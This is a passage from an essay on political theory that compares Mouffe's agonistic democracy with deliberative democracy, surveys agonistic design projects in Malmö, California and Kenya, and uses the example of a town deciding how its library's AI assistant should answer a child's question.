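Mouffe writes that people who reject the conflictual consensus still count as enemies rather than adversaries, and that they can't take part in the agonistic struggle. A resident who believes that same-sex attraction is a sin, and wants the assistant to send the twelve-year-old to his parents, can be an adversary if he accepts that his gay neighbors have an equal right to argue for a different reply. He would be an enemy in Mouffe's sense if he wanted to bar them from the meeting.

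It is unclear what should happen to him. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, recalls asking her about such people after a lecture at the University of Kent in 2011. She said that they ought to be excluded, but he couldn't tell whether she meant keeping their views out of politics or taking away their rights as citizens. Jones himself would leave small groups alone, as the United States has left the Amish, unless they became numerous enough to threaten stability. Mouffe argues that every democracy sets limits of this kind and should admit that they are political. That is candid, but it means that whoever currently has power will set those limits.

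Other agonists, such as William Connolly and Bonnie Honig, think the conflict can be gentler. Mouffe separates herself from these two in a footnote, saying that they take their idea of contest from Nietzsche or Hannah Arendt and leave open the possibility of a politics wholly in line with ethics. She thinks antagonism can be tamed but not eliminated. According to *Agonized liberalism*, Connolly's "agonistic respect" is an ethic of forbearance that aims to reduce hostility toward people who are different. Honig is concerned with what she calls remainders, the people and losses that any tidy settlement fails to accommodate. Fossen gives the example of Honig's criticism of Rawls on punishment. She argues that if citizens believe reason fully justifies a penal system, they stop noticing what is arbitrary in it.

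*Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice* argues that Mouffe's version of agonism is the more dangerous one, because the struggle between friend and enemy can override appeals to democratic norms, and because white nationalists are gaining ground in democracies. Mouffe would answer that the conflictual consensus prevents this, but her critics doubt that she can justify relying on such a consensus.

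### The agreement she seems to need

Knops accuses Mouffe of denying that people can reach a rational consensus while assuming that they have one on liberty and equality. He describes a reply by another philosopher, Gürsözlü, who says that these shared values are themselves a hegemony. Gürsözlü seems right on this point. Mouffe never claims that everyone would accept the values after neutral reasoning. They belong to a particular kind of society, and they exclude the people who reject them. So she does rely on an agreement, but it excludes some people, and she only calls agreement without exclusion impossible.

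But adversaries have to agree on more than Mouffe's formula suggests. Jones compares them to chess players who favor different openings but accept the same rules. Adversaries, however, argue about what equality requires, which is like chess players arguing about how a bishop moves. If they shared only the words "liberty" and "equality", they would have no way to conduct their dispute. They must also accept some definite rules, such as who may speak and when a vote counts, and Mouffe does say that adversaries accept common procedures. In practice, her conflictual consensus includes at least a basic constitution.

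Knops also charges that Mouffe's whole argument is a performative contradiction, because in making it she does what she says can't be done. She offers everybody reasons to conclude that reasons can't bring everybody to agree. In the interview, Mouffe says that she does not claim to have the truth about politics. She defends her view as the more useful one because it makes sense of events such as the breakup of Yugoslavia, which surprised people who thought that liberal democracy had won. This avoids the contradiction, but someone who merely recommends a view as useful can't also announce that the rival view is conceptually impossible. Mouffe could reply more simply that a person can give reasons to everyone without believing that everyone could be persuaded. The contradiction arises only if asserting something presupposes that all could agree to it, which is Habermas's theory, not hers.

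Knops also argues that if some agreements are less partial than others, a least partial one must be conceivable, and it would include everybody. This doesn't follow, because a series can keep decreasing without having a smallest member, as the fractions one half, one third, one quarter and so on do. But he is right that agreements can be compared. A library policy that answers the congregation's objection is less partial than one that ignores it, and one can see this without knowing what policy everyone would accept.

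### Deciding something by nine o'clock

Some critics complain that Mouffe tells people how to regard each other but not how to reach a decision. Jones wonders why enemies would agree to become adversaries, and quotes the political theorist Ilan Kapoor, who finds only "voluntarism" in Mouffe's answer. Bitterly divided societies have the most to gain from this change but are the least likely to make it. Kapoor also objects that without established procedures, participants have to write their own rules, and the more powerful will have more influence over the result. For example, women who do the housework after a day's paid work have less time for meetings.

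Mouffe's best defense is that she never offered a decision procedure. She describes what democratic institutions are for and expects parties, parliaments and elections to make the decisions. Vidiella (2013), in *Democracia*, objects that ruling out reasoned agreement in advance leaves people with pressure groups and majority votes, which is the aggregative model that Mouffe set out to replace.

An agonist can answer that a vote means something different when organized opponents have fought over it and the losers may try again. That is a real difference, but it concerns what happens before and after the vote. Which of the library's three policies wins can depend on the counting rule, and Mouffe doesn't help the town choose that rule. She also doesn't say how many people it should take to reopen the policy, or how soon they may do it. A policy that nobody can reopen isn't provisional, but if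 anyone can reopen it every week, the librarians can't keep the assistant's instructions stable.

### Whether a settlement can be wrong

The most serious objection concerns legitimacy. Mouffe writes that legitimacy always rests on "some form of successful power". She adds that power is not automatically legitimate, but that whenever a power has been able to impose itself, some people have recognized it as legitimate. Vidiella replies that this reduces an order's validity to whether it has won. She asks why, in that case, anyone should fight oppression or want more democracy. Brandão (2025), in *Interação social entre Habermas e Mouffe*, makes a similar complaint about political realism in general, and he counts Mouffe as a realist. It reminds him of Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* for whom justice amounts to the stronger dominating the weaker.

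Vidiella's example is Argentina's 2010 debate over same-sex marriage. Cardinal Jorge Bergoglio, later Pope Francis, wrote in a public letter that the bill was more than a political struggle and called it a move by "the father of lies", meaning the devil. Vidiella takes the letter as an attempt to mobilize Catholic passions against equal rights. She says Mouffe can't call this unreasonable and can only wait to see whose passions win.

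That is unfair to Mouffe, who does have a test. In the interview, she warns against treating opponents as evil, because people who do so stop recognizing their opponents' right to a point of view. The letter fails this test because it cast the bill's supporters as agents of the devil. But the test applies only to how people fight. If the bill's opponents had argued courteously and won, Mouffe could say, as a participant, that the result denied gay couples equality. The winners would say that they understood equality differently, and her theory holds that no rational argument can settle which understanding is correct. She could keep campaigning, but she could not claim that the losers had the better case in any sense the winners ought to recognize.

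Fossen suggests a way out by distinguishing two claims about reason. The strong claim is that an appeal to reason is always just an exercise of power. The weaker claim is that power always affects reasoning but reasons keep some force of their own. Mouffe sometimes seems to make the strong claim, and Vidiella's objection refutes it. The weaker claim is enough to support her main aim, that nobody should be able to place a settlement beyond challenge by calling it rational. It also lets the losers give reasons why the winners are wrong.

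If power affects every settlement, its presence can't be what makes a particular settlement bad. Fossen points out that critics still need a criterion for telling legitimate power from illegitimate power. The librarians exercise power over children when they decide what the assistant says, and parents do too when they forbid a question. Someone who objects to only one of these is using a standard that the theory of hegemony does not supply.

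### An ideal nobody expects to reach

Defenders of Habermas also reply that he treats the perfect discussion as a regulative idea, a standard that people use to guide and judge what they do without expecting to meet it. He has said that he never meant it as a blueprint for actual meetings. Vidiella adds that, on this view, every real agreement is open to revision, much as Mouffe wants. If so, Mouffe does not refute the ideal by showing that no meeting has ever been free of power. An ideal can be useful even if nothing meets it, just as physicists use frictionless surfaces in calculations though none exists.

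Mouffe knows that Habermas describes his ideal in this way. In the interview, she answers that the aim is still a rational consensus, an "us" without a "them", and that this denies that some conflicts can't be resolved by reason. People who pursue this aim will tend to see any remaining disagreement as a fault. Fossen describes two harms that agonists expect to follow. An apparent agreement hides the people it excludes, and anyone who keeps objecting is branded as unreasonable. The library's twelve holdouts, for example, would seem not to have listened during the six well-run meetings.

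Whether this happens is an empirical question, and Mouffe's evidence for it is broad. She says she warned during the years of Tony Blair's "Third Way" that a consensus in the political center would help right-wing populists, and that they have since grown as she expected. But party leaders who converge on the same economic policy are not deliberating with anyone, so we can learn little about Habermas's ideal from their failure. His ideal can also help holdouts by giving them grounds to complain that nobody has answered their objection.

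Mouffe's argument from Wittgenstein gives her a better reply. An unreachable ideal is still a good guide if every step toward it is an improvement, but she can deny that every step is. Suppose the chair asked residents to set aside their religion so that everyone could judge impartially. The discussion would be closer to the ideal of impartiality but worse, because it would leave out what the dispute was about. This objection is stronger against Rawls, who limits the reasons people may use on basic questions, than against Habermas, whose rules let anyone introduce any assertion. It also doesn't apply to every step toward the ideal. If the twelve could speak without fear of their neighbors, the discussion would follow Habermas's rules more closely and nobody would be worse off. So Mouffe has a good case against some uses of the ideal, but not for giving it up altogether.

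### Why contest is worth having

Even if people will always disagree and reason can't settle their disputes, it doesn't follow that they should keep contesting them. They might prefer a truce, or live apart, or hand the decision to a strong ruler, as Thomas Hobbes recommended. Mouffe tries to justify contest by calling pluralism a value in its own right. Fossen finds the argument circular, because Mouffe seems to value pluralism for making contest possible and contest for expressing pluralism. Mouffe also denies that all differences are valuable, so she must have some other standard for choosing among them.

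Fossen thinks this other standard is emancipation. Settlements harm the people they leave out, and contest gives those people a chance to expose the harm and reduce it. He contrasts this view with that of the political theorist David Owen, who values contest because it makes people better citizens. Mouffe doesn't say outright that emancipation is her premise, but she identifies democracy with challenging relations of subordination. The premise repairs much of her argument, because it explains why hiding a settlement's exclusions is worse than admitting them and gives critics a reason to prefer one hegemony to another.

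It also brings her closer to her opponents, since liberals and deliberative democrats oppose subordination too. Fossen therefore concludes that they differ from her mainly over how power and reason work, and much less over what is good. The premise also needs evidence, because a contest can wear out the people it should help. Fossen cites the political theorist Monique Deveaux, who finds that agonists have said little about how contest reduces harm.

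With this premise, the town has reason to let the library's twelve dissenters reopen the policy if it accepts that the policy may be hurting somebody and that the people who object are likely to notice the harm first. The case no longer depends on proving that agreement is impossible.

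## Agonism in design practice

If contest is valuable because it reduces harm, as Fossen's reading of Mouffe suggests, then projects built on contest should have produced some results. Designers have run such projects since the 2000s. They had to settle practical questions that Mouffe left to others, such as what an agonistic object looks like and who should take part.

### Ballots, robot dogs and a growling blender

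The American design researcher Carl DiSalvo gave designers much of their vocabulary for agonism. In 2010 he distinguished "design for politics" from "political design". Design for politics helps existing institutions work better, for example by making a ballot easier to read. Political design challenges the power relations behind those institutions and raises questions they don't ask. In the 2018 Domus interview *How can design contribute to democracy?*, he calls the first kind important but says it reduces democracy to a set of mechanisms and leaves out the ability to protest. At the library, a clearer ballot listing the three policies would be design for politics. A ballot that also showed who had drawn up the three options, and left room for a fourth, would come closer to political design.

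In *Adversarial Design*, DiSalvo (2012) uses the title phrase for objects that put agonism into practice. The book opens in spring 2002, with half a dozen toy robot dogs rolling across an overgrown former glass factory site in the Bronx. The artist Natalie Jeremijenko had given them wheels and pollution sensors to detect toxic residue. Their readings were crude, but each release of the dogs was a media event that raised the question of why only professionals with expensive equipment should decide what counts as contaminated.

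DiSalvo describes three tactics. One is "revealing hegemony," which means showing people power relations they normally don't notice. An example is the *Million Dollar Blocks* maps, which Laura Kurgan and her colleagues at Columbia University made in 2006. Crime maps usually mark where crimes happen, but these marked where prisoners had lived and added up what it cost to imprison them. For some city blocks the total was more than a million dollars a year, so a viewer might well ask what else that money could have done there.

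"Reconfiguring the remainder" means building with what the usual designs leave out. DiSalvo applies it to social robots, which manufacturers tend to make soothing and obedient. Kelly Dobson's *Blendie* (2003–04) is a 1950s blender that runs only when somebody growls at it and speeds up as the growl rises in pitch. People who have to growl at a blender to use it will notice how much they expect machines to adapt to them.

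The last tactic, "devices of articulation", links people and things into a group that has to deal with its own conflicts. In Usman Haque's *Natural Fuse* (2009), each household received a plant wired to a power socket. Together, the households could use only as much electricity as their plants offset by absorbing carbon. A user who needed more could set the switch to "selfish", but if the group then exceeded that limit, the system might kill a stranger's plant with a dose of vinegar.

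Adversarial design can be agonistic without being participatory, because these objects make a dispute vivid but don't necessarily involve the people it concerns. Designers can map prison spending from official records without asking anyone who lives on the blocks. *Provocation, Conflict, and Appropriation* (Hansson, Forlano and colleagues, 2018), which DiSalvo co-wrote, points out that a designer who works by provocation presents her own perspective and does not moderate other people's opinions.

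### Hip-hop on the city buses

The researchers who brought Mouffe into participatory design wanted both consensus and agonism. *Agonistic participatory design* (Björgvinsson, Ehn and Hillgren, 2012) reports on Malmö Living Labs, where the three researchers and their colleagues had run about 50 small experiments with about 500 participants since 2007. Malmö, in southern Sweden, had lost its major industries and become a university city of about 300,000 people, with many immigrants living in segregated suburbs. The researchers started without a brief. They looked for groups that Swedish society had marginalized, asked what those groups wanted, and then found companies or officials who might have a reason to work with them.

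One of the first was RGRA ("The Voice and Face of the Street"), a hip-hop organization of young first- and second-generation immigrants who were tired of news coverage that showed their neighborhoods only as trouble spots. They performed in Malmö's biggest grocery store on an instrument that turned the barcodes on groceries into hip-hop loops. Many of the city's Arab residents feel watched when they shop, and the researchers call the performance a challenge to the dominance of Swedish culture. This description gives the performance too much credit, since the store's owner had agreed to it.

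The bus project was more contentious. Some of the teenagers spent two hours a day on buses to and from school. At a workshop, somebody suggested fitting the buses with Bluetooth senders so that passengers could download RGRA's music to their phones. Do-Fi, a Bluetooth company, saw the idea as a new product. Veolia, which operated many of the routes, saw it as a service for commuters and hoped it might distract teenagers from wrecking the seats.

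But Veolia's international branch was also building transport infrastructure in East Jerusalem, which many Arabs regard as occupied Palestinian territory. RGRA's members stood to gain money and contacts, but some of them did not want to be associated with the company at all. RGRA eventually took part on condition that its logo never appear next to Veolia's in press material. It saw itself as working with the researchers and Do-Fi, and only indirectly with Veolia.

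This let people with incompatible views run an experiment together without pretending to agree. However, Veolia never had to defend its work in Jerusalem to anyone, and passengers would not have known there was a dispute. The partners also argued, again only among themselves, about who could patent the technology and why only advertisers could use the media space inside a bus.

RGRA did gain from its new contacts. Its members worked with the game company Ozma to build mobile-phone games that led players through the members' own neighborhoods, which other young people in Malmö considered dangerous. Björgvinsson and colleagues mention that one of the first routes was a murder mystery that passed the site of a real death, so it may have done little to improve the area's reputation. RGRA and Ozma later sold routes to the city and shared the profits, and RGRA formed a company with Do-Fi.

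### The women who would not be paired off

When the researchers asked officials whom to work with in Rosengård, a poor district of the city, the officials kept naming the same two well-established groups. RGRA put the researchers in touch with a less visible one, the Herrgård women's association. Five women had founded it because they felt excluded from Swedish society, and by then it had about 200 women as members, along with 200 children. Most were Afghan, and many could not read.

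The women offered to help newly arrived refugee orphans and cooked for a group of Afghan boys aged 15 to 19. The boys began to sing and said they had not eaten such food since leaving for Europe two years earlier. They liked the dinner so much that they protested against the meals at their housing unit and demanded the women's cooking every day. The researchers hesitated to take their side, because a fight with the company that housed them might have hurt the boys more than the food did.

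A longer dispute began when the lab introduced the association to a network of Swedish businesswomen. Women from the network wanted to pair individuals from the two groups, as did one of the lab's business partners, which had hired a facilitator for the meetings. The Herrgård women refused to continue unless they could approach Swedish society as a group, the one they had organized themselves. Both sides fought for women's rights, but the businesswomen started from the individual woman and the association from the collective. That made them something like adversaries in Mouffe's sense, and their dispute was still unresolved when the researchers wrote about it.

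The women also usually said little at home about their work, to avoid trouble. Many of their husbands were unemployed and had lost their authority in the family on arriving in Sweden, and a successful business would give the wives a standing that the husbands lacked. Somebody firebombed the association's premises twice in one summer. The women also had documents stolen, and they had not been able to get new premises. Björgvinsson and colleagues call the police and the authorities "alarmingly passive". They describe the attacks as a consequence of challenging authority, but they name neither the attackers nor a motive, so we can't tell whether the attacks had anything to do with the women's work with the lab.

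### An incubator in two parts

The city then decided to explore an incubator for social innovation, which would help people turn projects for their neighborhoods into lasting organizations. The city let the lab run three workshops on the incubator's design. The researchers gave the central role to six likely users, including RGRA, the Herrgård women, a magazine sold by homeless people, and some young men from one of the city's toughest areas who wanted to open a repair and recycling workshop. Civil servants, investors and business developers had supporting roles. Most accepted this, but a few of the most powerful left and pursued their aims in less public places.

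The municipality had wanted a central office with a small staff of business developers. Many participants preferred to spread the incubator across the districts, close to the people who would use it, and the group generally thought those people should be among its main owners. The civil servants who had to write the proposal didn't think the city council would accept this, so they split the proposal in two. The council would get a conventional incubator, and most of the workshops' ideas would go into "pre-incubators" to support grassroots projects at an earlier stage. The city agreed to pay for the incubator and started pre-incubators in some of its most troubled districts.

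The people who had walked out got the incubator they wanted without having to argue for it, though the split can be read as a skillful compromise, and the researchers admire the officials' drafting. Cohen's warning about parties that lose little by walking away applies to contests as much as to deliberation, because a contest also requires adversaries to take part.

### What the researchers thought they had left undone

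In 2010, Björgvinsson and colleagues wondered whether their match-making had been "too consensus driven". Two years later, they wrote that the incubator had left the existing hegemony largely unaltered. Their experiments had raised good questions, such as who may use the inside of a bus, but the contests had been too short-lived, and the team had not found a way to present the results forcefully enough to disturb anyone powerful.

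They also listed conflicts they might have made public, mostly as questions to themselves. They asked whether they and RGRA should have confronted the bus company over its digital space and its business in the Middle East, and whether they should have publicized the disagreement between the businesswomen and the association, or the violence against the women. They thought the incubator was the closest they had come to a lasting public contest, but even there they expected that the city might carry on as before.

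Funding explains some of this, since one funder expected new media products developed with private companies and another expected jobs. A lab that depends on Veolia's buses and on grants for business development will find it hard to openly oppose Veolia. *Counter-hegemonic practices*, a 2016 article, proposes alternating agonistic phases with phases of alliance-building. In Malmö, most of the concrete gains for participants, such as RGRA's company and its game routes, came from partners with compatible interests, while the contests mainly produced questions.

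### Whether the unions were already agonists

Björgvinsson and colleagues consider their agonistic view very much in line with the early Scandinavian projects, which challenged management's hegemony and used negotiation models to turn a struggle between enemies into one between adversaries. They grant that one could call their view a mere continuation of those projects, but add that designers face different challenges when they move from the workplace into public space.

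The history mostly supports the comparison. Ehn and his colleagues had rejected the harmony view, and the data agreements look like what Mouffe wants from institutions, since they strengthened the weaker side without treating the two sides' interests as the same.

But the unions in the early projects had members, dues and the ability to strike, and Swedish law obliged employers to negotiate with them. RGRA had none of these advantages in Malmö, and designers can't create a legal duty to negotiate by running a workshop. If Veolia had refused to discuss Jerusalem, the teenagers could only have given up their place on the buses.

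Björgvinsson, one of the Malmö researchers, later doubted the flattering picture of the early projects too. In a 2020 chapter, he and Keshavarz argue that designers largely set the terms of workers' participation and treated "the workers" as a single group with a single interest. On this view, the projects made conflict with management visible but hid conflict among the workers. UTOPIA, which Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticized for favoring skilled craftsmen, is an example.

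### The conflict inside the group

The same chapter returns to Malmö and is much harsher than the earlier papers. It discusses an unnamed youth music organization from Rosengård that matches the description of RGRA. In 2008 the lab helped the organization broadcast from mobile phones during *Musikhjälpen*, an annual charity event in which radio and television hosts spend six days locked in a glass house in a public square. The broadcasts were meant to give marginalized young people access to national media.

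The media company running the event and one of the researchers were also trying to sell a television program that the organization's leader would present. After the researchers held a debate without the young members, the lab and the company named the broadcast channel after the leader rather than the organization. During the same six days, a long-running conflict over premises in Rosengård, including a mosque, turned into clashes between occupiers and the police. The district administration had already tried to recruit some of the organization's leaders, and it then pressed the organization to show more activity in the area.

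Björgvinsson and Keshavarz write that these pressures together tore the organization apart. One faction demanded that the channel be shut down. The researchers had looked for hegemony in the mass media and the bus company, and had missed the power that they themselves and the leader held over the teenagers. They had also described the project as a success in their publications. The teenagers had pushed back all along, but the researchers had already decided who was vulnerable and what help those people needed.

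Björgvinsson and Keshavarz cite a newspaper's count of 345 research and development projects started in Rosengård between 2000 and 2011, none of which improved school results or employment. In 2014 the writer Nabila Abdul Fattah asked outsiders to stop turning residents into "laboratory rats". Residents may prefer to challenge the research itself rather than join a contest that a researcher opens on their behalf.

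In *A Critical Exploration of Agonistic Participatory Design*, Kraff (2019) examines how participants can use agonism to challenge the project itself, whereas designers usually describe it as a way to challenge power in society. Participants can question the project's power structures, disagree with its aims and renegotiate its terms. If the young musicians had been able to do this in 2008, they could have objected to the channel's name before anyone built the website.

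Kraff also identifies four difficulties, drawing on a community tourism project in Kenya. Some people aren't comfortable giving their views in an open forum. People differ in how well equipped they are to take part in a dispute. One project contains many hegemonies, so a group that is weak in one relation may be strong in another. A method that works in Sweden may not work elsewhere.

Her fieldwork in Dunga, a fishing village near the Kenyan city of Kisumu, shows how the third difficulty arises. *Co-production between PhD students and community members in an urban fishing village*, by Kraff, Jernsand and colleagues, describes local tour guides who ranked well below the larger private operators and wanted a better position. The women of the village lived with the effects of tourism but had little influence over it. A designer who helped the guides against the operators would side with the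 weaker party, but could still leave the women with as little influence as before.

Open forums would pose a similar difficulty in the Herero villages in Namibia, where young people were not expected to question an elder. A designer who insists on open argument there is imposing a procedure, as Mouffe accuses Habermas of doing. Agonism needs people who are willing to oppose each other in public, and some people are more willing than others, even within one Swedish or American town. Pierri, who studied participatory design in British mental health services, also examines agonistic models of participation critically. Hansson and colleagues report that her case shows the importance of feeling, time and recognition.

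Where people do have time together, they may learn to disagree better. *Reframing Participation* (Villari and Scupelli, 2026) summarizes a project by Maramotti and Chiaravalloti in Milan's San Vittore prison, in which young prisoners worked on a list of twenty tips for new arrivals. Older and younger participants clashed over how to handle anger, but came to treat each other as legitimate adversaries. This is a real achievement, and Mouffe's critics doubted that anyone could explain how such a change happens. But the change was in relations among the prisoners, and contesting how the prison treats them would be a harder test.

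### California's advisers and the agency's models

*Agonistic Arrangements* (Sivakumar, 2024) examines a dispute between the California Air Resources Board and a committee of environmental justice activists that advises it. The board, a government agency, plans how the state will cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and the committee represents the communities that suffer most from pollution. Sivakumar, a designer and social scientist, studied both bodies for three years, including 18 months of ethnographic research.

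The agency included the activists but asked them to contribute their expertise as suggested inputs to computer models, which projected the state's energy use, economy, air quality and health. Their larger objection was that the models assumed an economy the activists wanted to change. At a meeting in 2024, a co-chair of the committee told officials that they were stuck and that the agency's solutions did not fit what her communities needed. Nobody on the staff replied, and after a while she said they could move on because the agenda was long.

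Sivakumar calls such moments "suspended tensions" and designed workshops to revisit them. She turned her field notes into diagrams and cheaply printed sheets, then gave these back to the activists to discuss. She calls this an "agonistic arrangement".

The first workshop took place in 2022, after the agency had dismissed the committee's recommendations as not economically viable. Expert allies had been advising the activists to leave economics alone and concentrate on pollution. Sivakumar thought economics would decide the matter regardless, because the agency had to show that any regulation was economically feasible. Her diagrams traced the models' employment figures to federal statistics on industry jobs, which left out the work communities would have to do to make the plan succeed, such as health outreach, education and local oversight. One lawyer who had advised avoiding economics changed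 their mind, and a few days later the committee used the diagrams in its formal presentation to the agency. The committee later demanded a version of the model based on a care economy.

A later workshop dealt with a fuel standard that awards credits for methane made from cow manure. Activists objected that it rewarded large dairies for producing more waste near communities already suffering from it. On the workshop sheets, Sivakumar asked what the agency's carbon auctions would look like if they valued the health of soil and cattle instead of favoring the highest bidder. This was more speculative, but at a later meeting the co-chair challenged the agency's treatment of manure as "feedstock".

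Sivakumar reports no change in the agency's models as a result. She designed and evaluated the workshops, so her account is better evidence of how the activists sharpened their case than of how much influence they gained. The committee had become permanent by the second workshop, but it had won that status through its own pressure on the agency.

Both workshops included the activists and their allies but not the officials, which made them more like the union's own investigation at Örebro than the incubator workshops in Malmö. A weaker party that prepares separately can work out what it disagrees with, and settle some of its internal differences, before it faces an opponent with better data. Supporting this preparation may be the most useful thing designers have done for agonism so far, though it still depends on an opponent who has to listen.

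### What designers owe the people they expose

Separate preparation is also safer. Björgvinsson and colleagues concluded that the lab had to keep debates going while protecting the people involved, and admitted they had not worked out how. They regretted keeping conflicts private, but some of those they considered publicizing could have put the Herrgård women in more danger.

Mouffe's theory doesn't remove this problem. A person who throws a firebomb is not an adversary in her sense, and calling a meeting an agonistic space doesn't make anyone an adversary. Designers have to find out beforehand whether the participants' opponents, employers and relatives will tolerate open disagreement, because if those people won't, a public contest exposes participants to enemies.

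The women also risk more than the researcher, who can publish an account of the conflict and move on to the next grant while they go home to their husbands and neighbors. Participants therefore have a strong claim to decide what becomes public. EBA (2020), a Swedish government expert group on aid, passes on recommendations from Kraff's doctoral work that participants should be able to make informed decisions and raise concerns about a project "under safe circumstances". It also recommends describing participants in all their diversity, which would have helped the young musicians whose leader spoke for everyone.

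But silence also had drawbacks. The association had lost its premises and the authorities were doing little, so publicity might have forced the city to act. The designers could not know whether publicity would protect the women or provoke another attack. The women were better placed to judge, provided they understood what publication would involve and could refuse without losing the lab's support.

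A public argument can put someone at risk who isn't in the room. Suppose a mother at the library meeting argues for the full answer because her twelve-year-old son is the boy who asked whether it is a sin to like other boys. Her story might be the strongest argument anyone makes, but in a small town everybody would soon know who he is, and he has not agreed to that. The library could record the objection without her name, or let a librarian present it. The other residents would then find it harder to question her or to see how many families she speaks for, and some of the passion that Mouffe values would be lost. Those losses are worth accepting to avoid making a child the subject of a public dispute.

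## Positions that combine agreement and contest

After Malmö, a designer might reasonably want both contests and partnerships. Mouffe and Habermas are also closer than they sound, since her adversaries share some rules and he doesn't expect disagreement to end. The more practical question is what people need to agree on and what they can leave in dispute.

### Values, facts and preferences

In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) distinguish three kinds of consensus. Normative consensus is agreement on which values should come first, epistemic consensus is agreement on what a policy would do, and preference consensus is agreement on which policy to adopt.

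People can agree on a value, a belief or a policy without agreeing on the others. This happened in the dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. "Pragmatists" put the local community first, believed that the road helped it, and wanted to keep it open. "Preservationists" put the rainforest first, believed that the road harmed it, and wanted to close it. "Optimists" also put the rainforest first but wanted to keep the road, because tourism might make more people care about the forest. They therefore shared a policy with the Pragmatists and a value with the Preservationists.

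Each kind of consensus has a "meta" counterpart that requires less agreement. In a normative meta-consensus, opponents accept each other's values as legitimate without agreeing on which matters most. In an epistemic meta-consensus, they accept that a disputed belief is relevant to the issue and that a person could reasonably hold it. In a preference meta-consensus, they agree on which options are acceptable, or on what the choice between them is about. Dryzek and Niemeyer want people to reach this kind of agreement while disagreeing freely about the values, beliefs and preferences themselves.

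At the library, the father from the congregation and a librarian might agree that a family's faith and a child's curiosity both matter, that a blunt answer can upset a child who is alone with a machine, and that some children have nobody else to ask. They might also agree that the policies worth considering are the full answer, the short answer and the referral. He could still vote for the referral and she for the full answer.

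### AIDS policy in Colorado

In a harder case, 60 to 70 people in Colorado met monthly and then weekly to advise the state government on HIV policy. They included gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. In 1992 the state's voters had passed an initiative barring state and local governments from explicitly protecting the civil rights of gay men and lesbians. One gay activist refused to move forward until the group dealt with the need to treat AIDS as a public health issue and not a moral one. The fundamentalist Christians saw it as entirely moral, because they believed people who didn't see it that way would go on putting themselves in danger.

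Everyone wanted fewer people to suffer and die, but the talks stayed deadlocked until, after a long confrontation, both sides realized they wouldn't change each other's values. Their written agreement stated that prevention methods should suit the range of moral perspectives in a community. Both sides recommended moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians still disliked. Afterwards an argument about whether being gay is a choice threatened to escalate, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

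The two sides had not come to respect each other. The Christians still believed that the state should deny gay people legal protection, which by Mouffe's standard may make them enemies rather than adversaries. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that respect for persons isn't necessary, as long as each side accepts that the other's values may count in the policy. It surely helped that Colorado could send different material to different audiences, which is harder at a shared library terminal.

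### What the agreement does for a vote

Preference meta-consensus also helps with a more technical problem. When people vote on three or more options in pairs, the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result. The political scientist William Riker concluded from this that there is no such thing as the will of the people.

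In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that these circles disappear if voters' rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be placed in a line along which every voter has a favorite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The library's policies form such a line, from the full answer through the short answer to the referral, according to how much the assistant tells the child. All 100 residents' rankings fit this line. Fewer than half of the residents favor the full answer and fewer than half favor the referral, so the residents in the middle favor the short answer. A middle voter's favorite can't lose to any other option, because at least half the voters prefer it to that option. A resident who thought half an answer was worse than either a full answer or a referral would not fit the line, and enough such residents could bring back the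 circle.

But the town would still have to choose a counting rule, since other rules produce different winners from the same rankings.

A stronger agreement can remove that problem by reducing the options to two. A jury of twelve citizens considered five options for the Bloomfield Track, from sealing the road to closing it. At first, no option was the favorite of more than four jurors. As they talked, they found it more credible that any open road would lead to further development in the rainforest, and they decided that the real choice was between closing the road and everything else. By the end, seven favored closing it. Closure was not a compromise, since the moderate option of stabilizing the road's steep slopes would have beaten every other option at the start.

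Whoever defines the choice has a lot of power. When Australians debated becoming a republic, monarchists joined republicans who wanted a directly elected president in attacking the proposal as a "politician's republic". Voters then ranked the options by how elitist they seemed. After a deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens discussed the issue, participants ranked them from republican to monarchist. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that political leaders had manufactured the earlier agreement about what was at stake, so they judge a meta-consensus partly by how people reached it, and suggest Habermas's standards for discussion as one test.

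### Two objections to meta-consensus

Mouffe complains that deliberative democrats have to separate "mere agreement" from "rational consensus", and a theory of meta-consensus has to separate manipulated agreement from free agreement in much the same way. Such a theory also requires a group to decide which values are legitimate, which again means deciding who counts as reasonable. *Beyond the Dichotomy of Agonism and Deliberation* (Yamamoto, 2016) reports a similar objection from the political theorist Andrew Schaap. He argues that deliberation in societies divided by state violence presupposes a shared moral sense of what is reasonable, although the conflict is between two communities whose values can't be reconciled.

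Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that every meta-consensus excludes something, and they would not want one that included Nazi values. They reply that Mouffe needs one too, because she admits adversaries but excludes enemies. They are right, but the effect of their own tests depends heavily on who applies them. From agonists' writings they draw seven conditions for a legitimate value, such as that it is not dogmatic, does not deny other people's identity and does not subordinate others. By their count, the Colorado agreement met only three of the seven. If the mediator had used all seven to decide who could take part, the Christians would probably have been excluded and there would have been no agreement. A group is therefore better off using such tests to criticize an agreement than to choose who may negotiate it.

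The two sides also differ on whether people may reopen the meta-consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer would keep it open in clashes of identity but want it stable in deep moral conflicts, since it is hard to make a decision while still disputing its basis. It isn't clear how to tell the two kinds of conflict apart. Dryzek and Niemeyer count Colorado as a moral conflict, although the activists' and Christians' identities were also at stake. The twelve-year-old's question about whether it is a sin to like other boys is just as hard to classify.

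Deliberative democrats have a different objection, that their theory already combined agreement and contest. They have a point, because Habermas never asked everyone to rank values the same way. Knops argued in 2007 that Mouffe's agonism could fit within deliberation if it were adjusted somewhat to make it consistent, but Gürsözlü and Fives hold that the two are incompatible.

But "all along" is too strong. In a short statement, Dryzek writes that deliberative theorists use "consensus" to mean agreement on an action and on the reasons for it, and that he would "now" call meta-consensus one main purpose of deliberation. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) still found considerable uncertainty about what outcome deliberation should aim for. The 2006 article also changes Cohen's test of legitimacy from whether free and equal people could have agreed to the outcome to how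 far a free and reasoned meta-consensus structured it.

That change matters to the twelve residents who lose the library vote. Cohen's test requires the town to give them a policy they could have accepted for good reasons, whereas the new test requires it to recognize that their values were legitimate and that the choice was fairly framed. Such recognition is easier to provide, but it gives them a weaker reason to comply.

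### Taking turns in Malmö

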